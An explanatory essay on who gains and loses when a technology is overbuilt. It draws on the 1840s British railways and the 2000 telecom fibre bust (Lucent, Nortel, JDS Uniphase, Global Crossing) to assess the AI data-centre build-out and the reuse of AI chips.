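# Who gains when a new technology is overbuilt: chip makers, telecom fibre, bond-financed booms and the reuse of AI chips

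## What overbuilding is, and who can end up with the value

Overbuilding means installing more capacity than buyers will use at prices that repay its cost. The capacity can be railway track, optical fibre, oil wells, solar-panel factories or computer chips. The technology need not fail, since a railway can run full trains for a century and still be overbuilt if the fares never repay the people who paid for the track. Something close to this happened to British investors in the 1840s. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who studies investment manias, found that the country's railways nearly quintupled in length between 1840 and 1852, to 7,300 miles, and brought in about a quarter of the revenue their builders had expected. *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure*, an article from the IEEE Communications Society, gives these figures and puts the cost at over 7% of British GDP.

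The phrase "at prices that repay its cost" matters most here, because almost any working equipment finds users if the price is low enough. The owner has already spent the purchase price, so renting the equipment out for anything above the running cost (the cost of keeping installed equipment working, mainly power, cooling and staff) is better than leaving it idle. There is a wide range of prices between the running cost and the full cost at which equipment stays busy but the people who financed it lose money.

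### Three different falls

People discussing a technology "bust" often conflate falls in the industry's share prices, in orders for new equipment and in use of the installed capacity. These need not happen together, and they hurt different people.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, follow the usual practice in financial economics and split a share price into two parts: a fundamental part, which is the discounted value of the cash the asset will probably earn, and a bubble part, which lasts only while holders expect to sell to someone else for more. In the simplest version of the theory, the bubble part has to grow at investors' required rate of return, since otherwise nobody would hold it. When it disappears, the price drops but the equipment goes on working as before. Nobody observes the fundamental part directly, so an analyst who thinks a share is overpriced may have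 found a bubble or may have left some source of future growth out of the estimate. Wang and Chen therefore ask for several kinds of evidence before calling any segment of the AI market a bubble. As of May 2026, they found bubble-like pricing in some segments, such as highly valued private model developers and speculative data-centre projects, and solid earnings behind the largest public suppliers of infrastructure.

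Equipment orders depend on how much capacity buyers want to add that year, so they can collapse even while use is growing. A carrier with enough fibre for the next five years orders none, even if its traffic doubles every year.

Use of an overbuilt technology falls less often than the word "bust" suggests. During the 1990s telecom boom, the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a roughly twelvefold rise each year. Odlyzko found that for most of the boom it doubled once a year. Building for two years to match the first rate would leave about forty times the capacity needed at the second. Traffic grew quickly throughout, but the overbuilding was still enough to cut the share price of Level 3, one of the new fibre companies, by 95%.

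### Five parties and one network

Five parties can gain or lose when capacity is overbuilt: the hardware maker, the first owner, the lender, the later buyer who gets the asset cheaply, and the user. A small example with invented numbers shows how some of them can gain while others lose.

Suppose a company builds a network for 100, using 40 of its shareholders' money and 60 of borrowed money. All 100 goes to the hardware maker, which spends 70 on materials and labour and keeps 30. There turn out to be too few customers to support the rent the company had planned to charge, and it defaults before collecting anything. The lender seizes the network and sells it for 20, the best offer available. Because half-empty networks compete nearby, the new owner can charge only enough over the network's life to recover the 20. Users pay that 20 for a service they would have paid up to 50 for. Rents are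 net of running costs, and interest is left out.

| Party | Pays out | Gets | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware maker | 70 | 100 | +30 |
| First owner | 40 | 0 | −40 |
| Lender | 60 | 20 | −40 |
| Later buyer | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| User | 20 | a service worth 50 | +30 |
| All five | | | −20 |

The first owner and the lender lose 80 between them. Of that, 30 goes to the hardware maker and 30 to the users. Only 20 is waste in the economist's sense, because 70 of labour and materials went into something worth 50. If a new application led users to value the service at 90 and nothing else changed, their gain would rise to 70 and the five parties together would be 20 better off, but the investors would still have lost their 80. Investors' losses are therefore a poor guide to whether the building was a mistake for everybody else.

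The later buyer gains nothing here because the rent of 20 only covers the buyer's costs. A low purchase price leads to a gain only if the rent stays up, either because few rivals remain or because demand recovers while the network still works. If the rent were 35, the buyer would gain 15 and the users' gain would fall from 30 to 15. The split between them depends on how strongly the owners of cheap capacity compete.

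Users can gain from overbuilding without a default. If the first owner had borrowed nothing, it could have kept the network, charged the market rent of 20 and taken the whole loss of 80 itself, and users would have done just as well. Default changes who bears the loss and who can stay in business, because an owner who paid 20 for the network can stay in business on a rent too low to service a debt of 60.

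One company can also appear in several rows. A hardware maker that had also lent the 60 would make its profit of 30 but lose 40 on the loan, for a net loss of 10. Such overlaps are common in AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a study by Bank of Italy economists, divides the industry into hardware vendors such as Nvidia, cloud companies that own data centres and rent out computing, and AI labs that need computing to train and run their models. Google belongs in all three groups. Microsoft, a cloud company, invested over $13 billion in the lab OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and OpenAI then became a large customer for Microsoft's computing.

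In AI, the first owners are mostly the cloud companies, and the users are the labs and the labs' own customers. How much those customers gain from lower rents depends on how hard the labs compete with one another. The lenders' exposure is less clear. IEEE ComSoc notes that the largest technology companies generate far more cash than the fibre builders of the 1990s did, so a good part of any loss would fall on their shareholders. Borrowing is still a worry, though. New York Fed staff surveyed 20 finance professionals in March and April 2026 for the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, and the concerns they raised included debt-financed capital spending on AI.

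### How much innovators keep

The users' gain of 30 was an assumption. The economist William Nordhaus tried to measure something close to it for the whole US economy in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, a 2004 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* summarises the paper for general readers. Schumpeterian profits, named after Joseph Schumpeter, the theorist of entrepreneurship, are what an innovator earns beyond the normal return on investment and risk.

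Nordhaus started from the fact that when something costs less to make, either its price falls and customers benefit, or its price holds and the producer's profit rises. Three quantities determine what share of sales goes to Schumpeterian profits, the extra profits innovators earn. The first is how fast innovation raises productivity. The second is the fraction of the gain to society that the innovator captures in the first year, which Nordhaus calls appropriability. The third is how fast the extra profit shrinks as patents lapse, rivals copy the idea and better products arrive.

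For American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, he estimated that innovators kept 7% of the gain from an innovation in the first year, and that their share shrank by 20% a year. At that rate, it falls below 3% by the fifth or sixth year and below 1% after ten, while society continues to receive the full gain. Over the full life of the innovation, the innovator's share is about 2.2%.

Nordhaus acknowledged that this looks implausibly low for so inventive an economy. In support of the estimate, he noted that the after-tax return on the capital of non-financial corporations averaged 5.9% a year over four decades, very close to the cost of capital. If innovators commonly kept a large share of the value they created, that return should have been higher. He estimated that Schumpeterian profits account for only about 0.2 percentage points of it.

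He also applied the estimate to the internet shares of the late 1990s. If productivity growth in computers, software and telecommunications had jumped from 5% to 15% a year, and the companies could keep 90% of the resulting gain, their market value should have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. At the capture and erosion rates he had estimated for the whole economy, the justified rise was $400 billion. Nordhaus offered this as speculation, and the 90% was chosen to fit. Still, it shows how investors can be right about a technology and wildly overprice its makers' shares, by assuming that the makers can keep the gains.

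The 2.2% is an average over half a century and nearly every industry, and the share innovators keep varies widely. Forecasters give better weather forecasts away, while a drug company with a strong patent may keep a large part of what its drug is worth. The figure also depends on a model, and would be higher if innovators' profits eroded more slowly than the model assumes. More importantly, Nordhaus measured what innovators keep, but most people who lose money in an overbuilt industry bought equipment or lent against it rather than inventing anything. The estimate therefore supports the guess that users usually gain the most, but doesn't show how first owners or lenders fare.

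It is also not a forecast for Nvidia. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main segments of the AI hardware industry as oligopolies, in which a few firms earn high margins, protected by steep barriers to entry. Wang and Chen cite Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $75.2 billion in one quarter of 2026. Such high margins could shrink at Nordhaus's 20% a year, faster, or hardly at all, depending partly on whether customers keep needing new chips.

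### From fibre to AI chips

Three earlier episodes are relevant to that question. Telecom companies spent over $100 billion on fibre networks around 2000, and much of the fibre then sat unused for more than a decade. Shale oil and gas producers and solar panel makers borrowed to expand in the 2010s, which benefited their customers. Cryptocurrency miners bought graphics chips in bulk and sold many of them second-hand once mining became unprofitable.

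The AI build-out is already very large. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will spend more than $720 billion on capital equipment and construction in 2026, nearly three times what they spent in 2024, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). In *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), the technology analyst Charles Fitzgerald adds up the four companies' own guidance and gets $720–740 billion: $220 billion from Amazon, $195–205 billion from Google, $170 billion from Microsoft and $135–145 billion from Meta. They spent over $210 billion of it between July and September, 84% more than in the same months of 2025. Microsoft had cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, which is a symptom of shortage.

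These totals are only a rough proxy for spending on AI. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) notes that some of the big American cloud companies' spending is unrelated to AI, and that the usual count omits private companies and firms outside the United States. The bank forecasts more than $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide.

On the evidence of December 2026, the industry has not overbuilt. AI chips are scarce and the rents for them are rising, so a glut is only a scenario to think through. Carpinelli and colleagues calculated in January that, at the utilisation and prices of the time, new AI data centres could soon add about as much to US GDP through the services they sell as the investment in them had added. The calculation holds only if those prices last. The consultancy Bain estimated in 2025 that the build-out would need $2 trillion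 of AI revenue a year by 2030 to pay for itself, and much of the use that would supply such revenue has yet to develop. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, found in its December outlook that AI investment was lifting world growth but that fewer than 10% of individuals use the technology every day. That low figure could mean that demand has room to grow, or that much of the building rests on expectation.

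If the expectation did fail, who gained would depend mostly on how long the equipment lasts and how many other uses it has.

Suppose the network that users valued at 50 provided service worth 5 a year for ten years. If it wore out after three years, its service would be worth only 15 in all. Nobody would pay 20 for it, and the lender would lose at least 45 instead of 40. A short life also leaves less time for demand to catch up. Fibre could lie unused until video streaming filled much of it in the early 2010s, but according to IEEE ComSoc, analysts in 2025 gave most AI processors a useful life of three to five years. A chip may run for longer than that but no longer be worth its electricity once newer chips do the same work for less.

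Other uses limit how far the resale price can fall. If a second industry would pay 35 for the same network, the lender sells for 35 and loses 25. Optical fibre carries any kind of data, so almost any growth in communication can fill it. A chip built to mine one cryptocurrency can do very little else. AI chips fall in between, and other uses support their resale price only while the chips are still worth running. A data centre's land, building and power connection outlast several generations of chips, so a later buyer might pay well for those and almost nothing for the processors.

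## Why equipment makers' sales fall further than use does: telecom suppliers after 2000

In the example of a network that cost 100, the hardware maker gained 30, but from a single sale. A maker with factories and research staff needs new sales every year, and orders can collapse even while use of the network is growing. How far orders fall depends on how fast customers had been expanding their networks and how much of their equipment needs replacing.

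### The accelerator

A supplier's sales in any year have two parts. One is equipment that adds to its customers' capacity. The other is replacement demand, meaning purchases that only make up for equipment that wears out or that its owners retire. If K is the customers' capacity at the start of the year, g the fraction by which they expand it and d the fraction they replace, then

sales = (g + d) × K

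with sales measured in the same units as capacity. Economists call this relation the investment accelerator. K changes slowly, because most of last year's equipment is still there. But g can drop from 60% to nothing in a year.

Suppose customers start with 100 units of capacity, replace 20% of it each year and expand by 60%. They buy 20 units to replace and 60 to expand, so the supplier sells 80. The next year they start with 160 units. If they stop expanding but keep using all 160, they buy only the 32 they need for replacement, and the supplier's sales fall 60%. If they need 10% less capacity the year after that, they replace only 16 of the 32 units that wear out. That 10% fall in needed capacity halves the supplier's sales, leaving them 80% below their peak.

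Sales can also fall while customers are still expanding. If customers replace 20% of their installed base of 160 in the second year, they must also expand it by 30% for the supplier to sell 80 again. If they expand by 20%, which would be a boom in most industries, sales drop to 64.

The example assumes that customers use all the equipment they own, but after overbuilding they don't. Suppose they have installed 160 units but need only 100. If the number they need then grows by 20%, to 120, and 32 units wear out, they still have 128, so they order nothing.

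Assuming a steady replacement rate of 20% is also generous, because most of the equipment is nearly new after a boom. Suppose every unit lasts exactly five years and sales have been growing by 60% a year. In the first year without growth, customers replace only the units they bought four years before the peak, when sales were about 15% of their peak level, so the supplier's sales fall by 85%. Sales then climb as the larger purchases of the boom years wear out, and could return to their peak level five years after the peak if customers still wanted all that capacity.

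How soon replacement orders revive sales depends on how long the equipment lasts. Fibre can stay in the ground for decades. With a replacement rate of 5%, sales in the example would fall from 65 to 8, and the maker could not count on replacement orders to bring them back. Analysts assume AI chips have a useful life of three to five years, which would bring those orders much sooner.

### Six suppliers

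Telecom carriers halved their capital investment after 2000, according to the Columbia University economist Eli Noam, who dates the industry's stabilisation to 2004 (Noam 2006). Internet traffic kept growing through these years. The number of ordinary telephone lines fell, but carriers cut investment mainly because they already had more capacity than they could fill and many could no longer borrow.

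If carriers halve their spending, the accelerator predicts that their suppliers' sales will also halve. Sales at several of the best-known suppliers fell considerably further. The table uses each company's own financial years.

| Supplier | Main telecom products | Sales at the peak | Sales after the fall | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciena | Long-distance optical systems | $1.6 billion (2001) | $0.28 billion (2003) | −82% |
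| JDS Uniphase | Lasers and other optical components | $3.2 billion (2001) | $0.68 billion (2003) | −79% |
| Lucent | Most kinds of network equipment | about $29 billion (2000) | $8.5 billion (2003) | −70% |
| Nortel | Most kinds of network equipment | $27.9 billion (2000) | $9.5 billion (2004) | −66% |
| Corning | Optical fibre and cable | $7.1 billion (2000) | $3.1 billion (2003) | −56% |
| Cisco | Routers and switches | $22.3 billion (2001) | $18.9 billion (2002) | −15% |

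Published figures for the fall in a company's sales often differ, usually because the company bought or sold divisions along the way. Lucent, the former equipment arm of the American telephone company AT&T, is the worst case. *The rise and demise of Lucent Technologies* (Lazonick and March, 2010) puts its 2006 sales at 21% of their 2000 level, a fall of 79%. But Lucent had spun off its office-telephone business as Avaya in 2000 and its chip business as Agere in 2002, and both continued to make sales that Lucent no longer reported. For the businesses Lucent still had in 2003, revenue fell by 26%, 42% and 31% in three successive years, which compounds to 70%. The table uses the 70% figure, although part of that fall comes from the sale of Lucent's optical fibre business in 2002.

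Nortel, a Canadian company, was Lucent's main North American rival. Nortel Networks' *Form 10-K* (2002), its annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives revenue of $27.9 billion for 2000 and $17.5 billion for 2001. The later low comes from Nortel's *Form 10-K* for 2008, which its main operating subsidiary filed.

All of these falls in sales could have happened without a fall in use. If customers had been expanding their stock of equipment by 35% a year and replacing 10% of it, and then merely stopped expanding, the accelerator would give a 70% drop in sales, the same as Lucent's. This doesn't prove that it happened that way, but it does mean that a supplier's collapse is weak evidence about whether people still want what the equipment does.

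### Why some fell further than others

One reason is the mix of products suppliers sold. Between fiscal 2001 and 2003, Lucent's sales of optical networking equipment fell by 78%, from $3.1 billion to $0.7 billion, while its wireless sales fell by 42%. Carriers had overbuilt their long-distance optical networks most, but mobile networks still needed equipment as subscribers joined. Ciena sold mainly optical systems, so it had few other sales to offset the fall. Cisco sold much of its equipment to ordinary businesses for their own offices, and those customers had not built years ahead of need.

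Some customers also went out of business. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, a Richmond Fed article, that the boom and bust can be understood only through changes in regulation and technology, which had made market forecasts very uncertain and, as it turned out, very inaccurate. In the United States, new rules had let many new local telephone companies into the market. Many of them bought equipment on borrowed money and failed. The accelerator treats customers as a single body that adjusts its capacity, and leaves out customers that go bankrupt and whose equipment is then sold in competition with new equipment.

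Sales can fall even further for suppliers one step back in the chain. JDS Uniphase sold components mainly to companies such as Lucent, which built them into systems for carriers. Suppose the systems maker in the earlier example keeps a quarter of a year's sales in stock. At sales of 80 it holds 20 units of components. When its sales drop to 32 it needs only 8 in stock, so it uses the other 12 and orders 20 instead of 32. Its own sales have fallen by 60% and its component supplier's by 75%.

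JDS Uniphase's *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2002 lists among the company's troubles that systems makers were running down their stocks and that several of the carriers they supplied, including WorldCom and Global Crossing, had gone bankrupt. Lightwave's *JDS Uniphase sales down 63%* (2002) reports that cancellation fees, which some customers paid to get out of their orders, made up about a tenth of the company's sales in the quarter to June 2002. So even the $222 million it booked that quarter overstated the demand for its products.

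JDS Uniphase's 79% fall in sales reflects more than its position in the supply chain. The company was also concentrated in the most overbuilt part of the network, as was Ciena, whose sales fell slightly further even though it sold directly to carriers. These six companies are too few to separate the two effects. Acquisitions also account for part of JDS Uniphase's peak. Its sales rose elevenfold between fiscal 1999 and 2001, a period in which it took over three large optical companies.

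### From lost sales to losses

Profits fall faster than sales because many costs stay the same when sales drop. Suppose a supplier with sales of 80 spends 40 on materials and production labour and 20 on research, buildings and sales staff, for a profit of 20. If sales fall to 32, spending on materials and production labour falls to 16, but the supplier loses 4 because its other costs stay at 20 until it closes sites and lays people off.

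Nortel's research spending fell by only 11% in 2001, while its revenue fell by 37%, so research went from 13% of revenue to 18%. Research is hard to cut because a company that stops developing products will have little to sell when orders return. JDS Uniphase fared worse. In fiscal 2002 its goods cost $1.17 billion to make and sold for $1.10 billion, before any spending on research or sales staff.

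So the suppliers made deep job cuts. Nortel had about 94,500 employees at the start of 2001, 52,600 at the end of that year and around 30,000 by the end of 2008. JDS Uniphase went from 29,000 in early 2001 to 9,000 in July 2002, and to about 5,500 a year later. Corning announced 12,000 job cuts in 2001 and another 6,800 in 2002. Lazonick and March report that Lucent had 153,000 employees in 1999 and 29,800 in 2006, though many of those who left went with businesses it spun off.

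The reported losses look even more extreme. JDS Uniphase lost $56.1 billion in fiscal 2001 on sales of $3.2 billion, and $50.1 billion of that loss was a write-down, a cut in the recorded value of its assets. These assets were mostly goodwill, the amount paid for a company above the value of its identifiable net assets. JDS Uniphase had paid for its acquisitions largely in its own shares, and accounting rules required it to value those shares at their price when it announced each deal, near the top of the market. The write-down reversed a value that the high share price had created, and it used no cash. It is therefore weak evidence about the company's factories or lasers.

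JDS Uniphase paid for the companies it bought with its own shares. Former owners who kept the shares lost nearly all of what they had been paid, while those who sold early did well. Some executives of SDL, a laser maker that JDS Uniphase took over in February 2001, also did well. They received $300.9 million for giving up rights under their contracts and agreeing not to compete.

Nortel's $12.4 billion write-down of intangible assets in the second quarter of 2001 also came from its acquisitions. Inventory write-downs are different, because the company has already spent the money on parts and finished goods that nobody will buy. Lucent took $2.4 billion in such charges in fiscal 2001, about 11% of its revenue, and Cisco took more than $2 billion in the spring of that year. These charges are the direct cost of planning production for growth that then stops. Lucent's net losses, which also included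 losses on loans to customers that could not repay, came to $16.2 billion in fiscal 2001 and $11.8 billion in fiscal 2002, according to CRN's *Lucent Reports Net Loss of $2.81 Billion in Fourth Quarter* (2002).

Equipment makers' share prices also fell further than their customers'. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that Standard & Poor's index of communication-equipment makers fell 86% between March 2000 and September 2001, while the indexes of long-distance carriers and communication services fell 65% and 43%. Shareholders lost $793 billion in the equipment makers, $113 billion in the long-distance carriers and $150 billion in the communication services companies.

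The equipment makers' loss of $793 billion, or 86% of their value, means that investors had valued them at about $920 billion, against roughly $520 billion for the two carrier groups whose investment supplied much of the makers' sales. The comparison is rough, since the makers also sold abroad and to other industries. Still, investors seem to have priced the makers as though the carriers would keep building for many years. The makers depended on the network's growth, while the carriers at least had customers paying every month.

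### Why some survived

JDS Uniphase had time because it held plenty of cash and almost no debt. It had financed its growth by issuing shares, which led to very large write-downs but left it with only $8.9 million in long-term obligations in mid-2002. JDS Uniphase (2003) reported $1.23 billion in cash and short-term investments in its results for the year to June 2003, and its operations had used $52.5 million in the last quarter. At that rate the money would have lasted almost six years.

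It also had customers outside telecoms. One of its two divisions made thin optical coatings for displays, and pigments that change colour with the angle of view, which governments use on banknotes. In fiscal 2003 this division's sales rose 17% to $343 million, and it made an operating profit of $53 million. The telecom division's sales fell 58% to $333 million, and it lost $229 million. The coatings and pigments division had been a small part of the company at the peak, but now made about half of its sales.

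Corning's recovery took a similar route. The company had been making glass since the nineteenth century, and optical fibre was its latest success. It reported a loss from continuing operations of $1.8 billion in 2002, on sales of $3.2 billion, and a loss of only $223 million in 2003, though sales were slightly lower. Its costs fell before demand recovered, and growth then came from glass for flat-panel screens. By 2008 Corning was reporting its sixth straight year of improvement, and it credited that year's strong first half largely to its display business.

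Lucent and Nortel sold optical, wireless, voice and data equipment, but this range did not protect them because they sold most of it to the same carriers, which cut their spending on nearly everything at once. Lucent's sales fell in every main product line in both 2002 and 2003. Corning and JDS Uniphase were helped by products they sold to television makers and banknote printers, which had no telecom debts.

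The accelerator explains the end of Lucent and Nortel less well. Lucent was larger and more profitable than Nortel, Alcatel and Ericsson in 1999, but smaller than all three by 2006. Lazonick and March note that the three rivals also suffered severe declines in the same bust. Something particular to Lucent must therefore explain its fall from first to last, and they look for it in how its strategy, organisation and finances interacted. In December 2006 Lucent became a subsidiary of Alcatel, a French company that was by then almost twice its size.

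Nortel lasted until January 2009, eight years after its sales began to fall. The bust had weakened its balance sheet, and it never earned enough to rebuild it. During 2001 alone, its long-term debt rose from $1.6 billion to $4.5 billion and the book value of its shareholders' equity fell from $29.1 billion to $4.8 billion. Between 2004 and 2008, its main operating subsidiary had revenue of $9.5 billion to $11.4 billion a year but made operating profits only in 2006 and 2007, and those were small.

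Nortel also damaged itself. The SEC (2007) accused four former senior executives of accounting fraud meant to close gaps between the company's real performance and what Wall Street expected. Nortel then spent cash on settling shareholders' lawsuits, repeated restructuring and its pension plans. When customers froze their spending in the financial crisis of late 2008, it had $2.4 billion in cash but more than $4 billion in public debt, and no prospect of borrowing more. It filed for protection from its creditors on 14 January 2009, one day before a $107 million interest payment fell due (OBJ, *‘Nortel did not need to die’*, 2019).

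*Key lessons learned from the demise of Nortel* (University of Ottawa, 2014), which draws on three years of interviews with Nortel's customers and executives, attributes the company's failure to both outside shocks and managers' decisions. That seems right. The collapse in orders cut Nortel's sales by two thirds, but Corning and JDS Uniphase lost as much or nearly as much and survived. Debt and low profits left Nortel unable to withstand the next recession.

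### The business and the shareholder

Even the suppliers that survived took a long time to regain their old size, partly because of the accelerator. In the earlier example, customers have 160 units and have stopped expanding. If they start expanding again at a healthy 10% a year and still replace 20%, the supplier's sales are 48 in the first year of the recovery. Sales do not pass the old peak of 80 until the seventh year, when customers own 77% more equipment than they did when the boom ended. Falling prices per unit of capacity would lengthen the recovery further.

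The real recoveries were slower than that. Corning did not pass its 2000 sales until 2011. Ciena passed its 2001 sales in the same year, but only after buying Nortel's optical business out of bankruptcy. JDS Uniphase never passed its 2001 sales before it split in 2015 into Lumentum, which makes lasers and optical components, and Viavi, which makes test instruments and kept the coatings business. In fiscal 2025 the two together sold about $2.7 billion, still less than JDS Uniphase sold in 2001, even before adjusting for 24 years of inflation. The suppliers' growth since then owes much to AI. Lumentum makes lasers for the optical links inside AI data centres, and Corning makes the fibre and cable. Fibre optics became as important as investors in 2000 believed it would, but its suppliers waited about 25 years for another boom of that size.

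Shareholders who bought at the peak fared worse than the companies. JDS Uniphase's shares closed as high as $135.94 in the summer of 2000 and stood at $2.31 in August 2002, when they would have had to rise 59-fold for such a buyer to break even. Nortel's shares reached $89 in New York in the third quarter of 2000 and had fallen to $5.07 by the end of February 2002. In 2009 the stock exchange delisted them, and the company put all its business units up for sale.

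People inside the industry did not see the fall in sales coming either. On 13 February 2001 JDS Uniphase sold its Zurich subsidiary to Nortel, one of its customers, for 65.7 million Nortel shares, then worth $1.95 billion. Two days later Nortel revised its forecasts for the year. Within months JDS Uniphase had sold 41 million of the shares for $659 million, a little over half their value on the day of the deal.

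The companies that bought the pieces of Nortel did much better. Research Money (2014), a Canadian newsletter, reported the Ottawa researchers' finding that these buyers recovered what they had paid in less than two years, and that the businesses still earned them billions of dollars. A buyer in 2009 paid a bankrupt seller's price for products and customers that Nortel's shareholders had spent many years and tens of billions of dollars building up. The same researchers think Nortel could have been saved, so they had some reason to stress how good a bargain its parts were. But even if the payback took longer, businesses that could not support Nortel's debts, pensions and restructuring costs were worth buying without them.

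Cisco was the best of the six for patient shareholders, since it had the mildest fall and never came near bankruptcy. Its revenue passed its 2001 peak in fiscal 2005, but its share price did not close above its March 2000 high until December 2025. Dividends, which Cisco began paying in 2011, helped shareholders break even somewhat sooner, but US consumer prices had almost doubled since 2000.

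## How unused fibre changed hands and who gained from it

The prices paid for failed carriers measure the value of overbuilt capacity more directly than the prices paid for Nortel's businesses after it failed. The carriers' buyers took over working networks, while Nortel's buyers took over its products and customers.

### From borrowing to bankruptcy court

Companies laid about $90 billion of fibre at the height of the boom, according to Young's *Why the Glut In Fiber Lines Remains Huge* (Wall Street Journal, 2005). They borrowed much of the money on forecasts that internet traffic would double every 100 days. An earlier Journal article, Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, traced that figure to UUNet, an internet carrier owned by WorldCom. People familiar with the matter told Dreazen that UUNet routinely counted its fibre capacity as traffic, so part of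 the evidence for demand was a measure of how fast UUNet was building.

More than a dozen companies built expensive networks, often along the same routes. Any rent above the running cost was better than none, so carriers with empty lines cut their prices to win business. A year's lease of a 155-megabit line between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million in early 2000 and $200,000 about two years later, according to Light Reading, a trade publication. Wired (2004) reported that prices between US cities had dropped another 55% in a year, while internet traffic worldwide had more than doubled. A carrier that sold twice as much at prices 55% lower would have taken in 10% less money.

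The carriers' interest payments did not fall with their prices, and many defaulted. Most of the big American ones filed under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, which lets a company keep operating while a court settles how much each creditor gets, so their fibre stayed on the market. A carrier that came out of Chapter 11 had shed much of its debt and could charge less than a rival still paying its lenders in full. Dreazen warned in 2002 that this might set off a second wave of failures. Two years later the chairman of Band-X, a telecom service provider, told Wired that it was one reason prices had still not settled.

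### Global Crossing

Gary Winnick, a Los Angeles financier, founded Global Crossing in 1997. It grew to own more than 100,000 miles of fibre in 27 countries, and investors once valued it at over $50 billion. Odlyzko, whom lawyers consulted in some of the later litigation, wrote about its forecasts in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a 2023 discussion among network engineers. The company correctly assumed that demand would roughly double each year, a better forecast than most. But it wrongly expected rivals to struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. Those rivals believed much higher forecasts of demand, and so they obtained what they needed. Odlyzko adds that Global Crossing's expansion into networks on land also contributed to its failure.

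Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 2002, listing assets of $22.4 billion and debts of $12.4 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Crossing to Be Sold at Bargain-Basement Price*. The asset figure includes businesses the company had bought, so the network probably cost less to build. In May, Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong and Singapore Technologies Telemedia offered $750 million for 79% of the reorganised company, and the creditors refused. WorldCom then filed for bankruptcy, and in August the creditors accepted $250 million for 61.5%. The first offer valued all the shares at about $950 million and the second at about $405 million, less than 2% of the listed assets.

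Hutchison later withdrew, and ST Telemedia completed the purchase alone in December 2003. The old shareholders got nothing, although Winnick had already sold more than $575 million of stock. The banks had claims of $2.26 billion and could expect to recover 22.7 cents on the dollar, according to GlobalCapital's *Global Crossing Bank Holders Find Equity Value*. Bondholders had claims of $3.8 billion and were to get 24.67% of the new shares. At the price ST Telemedia paid, those shares were worth about $100 million, or less than 3 cents on the dollar.

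By the autumn of 2003 the bonds were trading at around 9 cents. That price implied a value of about $1.4 billion for all the new shares, and an analyst valued ST Telemedia's stake at $865 million, three and a half times what it was paying. In 2011 Level 3 bought Global Crossing for about $3 billion, including debt.

### Williams Communications

The Williams Companies, an Oklahoma energy group, entered telecoms in 1985 by threading fibre through pipelines it no longer used. It sold most of that network ten years later to the company that became WorldCom. In January 1998 it started again through a subsidiary, Williams Communications, which had finished a 27,000-mile network by the end of 2001. This history comes from the subsidiary's annual report, filed under its later name (WilTel Communications, *Form 10-K/A*, 2003).

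Williams Communications filed for bankruptcy in April 2002 with assets of $5.99 billion and debts of $7.15 billion. According to CRN's *Level 3 Bids For Williams Communications*, it had run up the debts building its network, so the two figures give a rough idea of what the network cost. The company failed even though revenue from the network rose from $0.67 billion in 2000 to $1.05 billion in 2002.

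The buyer was Leucadia National, a holding company that later also had interests in timber, plastic netting and two wineries. It invested $150 million in the business and paid the former parent $180 million for its claims. In return it got 44% of the new shares, as Converge Digest's *Leucadia to buy out remaining interest* reports, and unsecured creditors got about 54%. At that price, all the shares were worth $750 million. Including the roughly $520 million of remaining debt, the business was worth about $1.3 billion, less than a fifth of what it had owed.

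In Value Investors Club's *Williams Communications WTEL*, one investor calculated that the same price valued the bondholders' claims at about 16.5 cents on the dollar. The banks did far better. GlobalCapital's *Bid Buzz Causes Williams Communications To Jump* reported their loans at prices in the mid to high 80s, in cents on the dollar, after reports that Level 3 had bid $1.1 billion, enough to repay them in full. Global Crossing's banks recovered about a quarter as much, so ranking ahead of the bondholders did not guarantee a good recovery.

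The new company, WilTel, was free of most of its old debts but still lost money because the rates it could charge kept falling. Leucadia bought out the other shareholders, and in December 2005 it sold WilTel to Level 3 for $460 million in cash plus Level 3 shares then worth $339 million. Leucadia's annual report for 2005 shows a pre-tax gain of $244 million on the sale.

Leucadia also kept WilTel's past losses, which it could set against its own future profits. At the end of 2005 the whole group had $5.1 billion of these losses, worth up to $1.8 billion in federal tax. Only part of that came from WilTel, but WilTel's losses may well have been worth more to Leucadia than the gain on the network. If so, much of Leucadia's profit from the purchase came at the expense of the US Treasury.

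### Why the networks sold for so little

Low prices could mean that the networks weren't worth much. Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity*, give another reason, known as the fire-sale argument. The company that can get the most out of a specialised asset is usually another company in the same industry. But whatever bankrupted the seller has probably hurt its rivals too, so they can't raise the money to bid, and the asset goes to a buyer who has cash but less use for it.

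Suppose a rival carrier could have earned 35 from the network that cost 100 to build and sold for 20, because it already had customers and engineers. An outsider would have to hire a staff and could earn only 20. If no bank will lend to the rival, the network sells for 20, and the creditors lose another 15 only because the rival could not borrow. Shleifer and Vishny treat this expected loss as a cost of borrowing, which should limit how much a company borrows when its rivals are likely to get into trouble at the same time.

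Data on defaults support the argument. *Does industry-wide distress affect defaulted firms?* found that creditors of defaulted firms recover less when the whole industry is in distress and its surviving companies are short of cash. The effect was strongest where the assets were of little use to other industries.

Fibre fits the description. It can carry any kind of data, but only a network operator can use it, and in 2002 most operators were in trouble. The buyers were a Singaporean company and a conglomerate that also owned wineries. Level 3 could make a rival bid because a group led by Warren Buffett had just invested $500 million in it.

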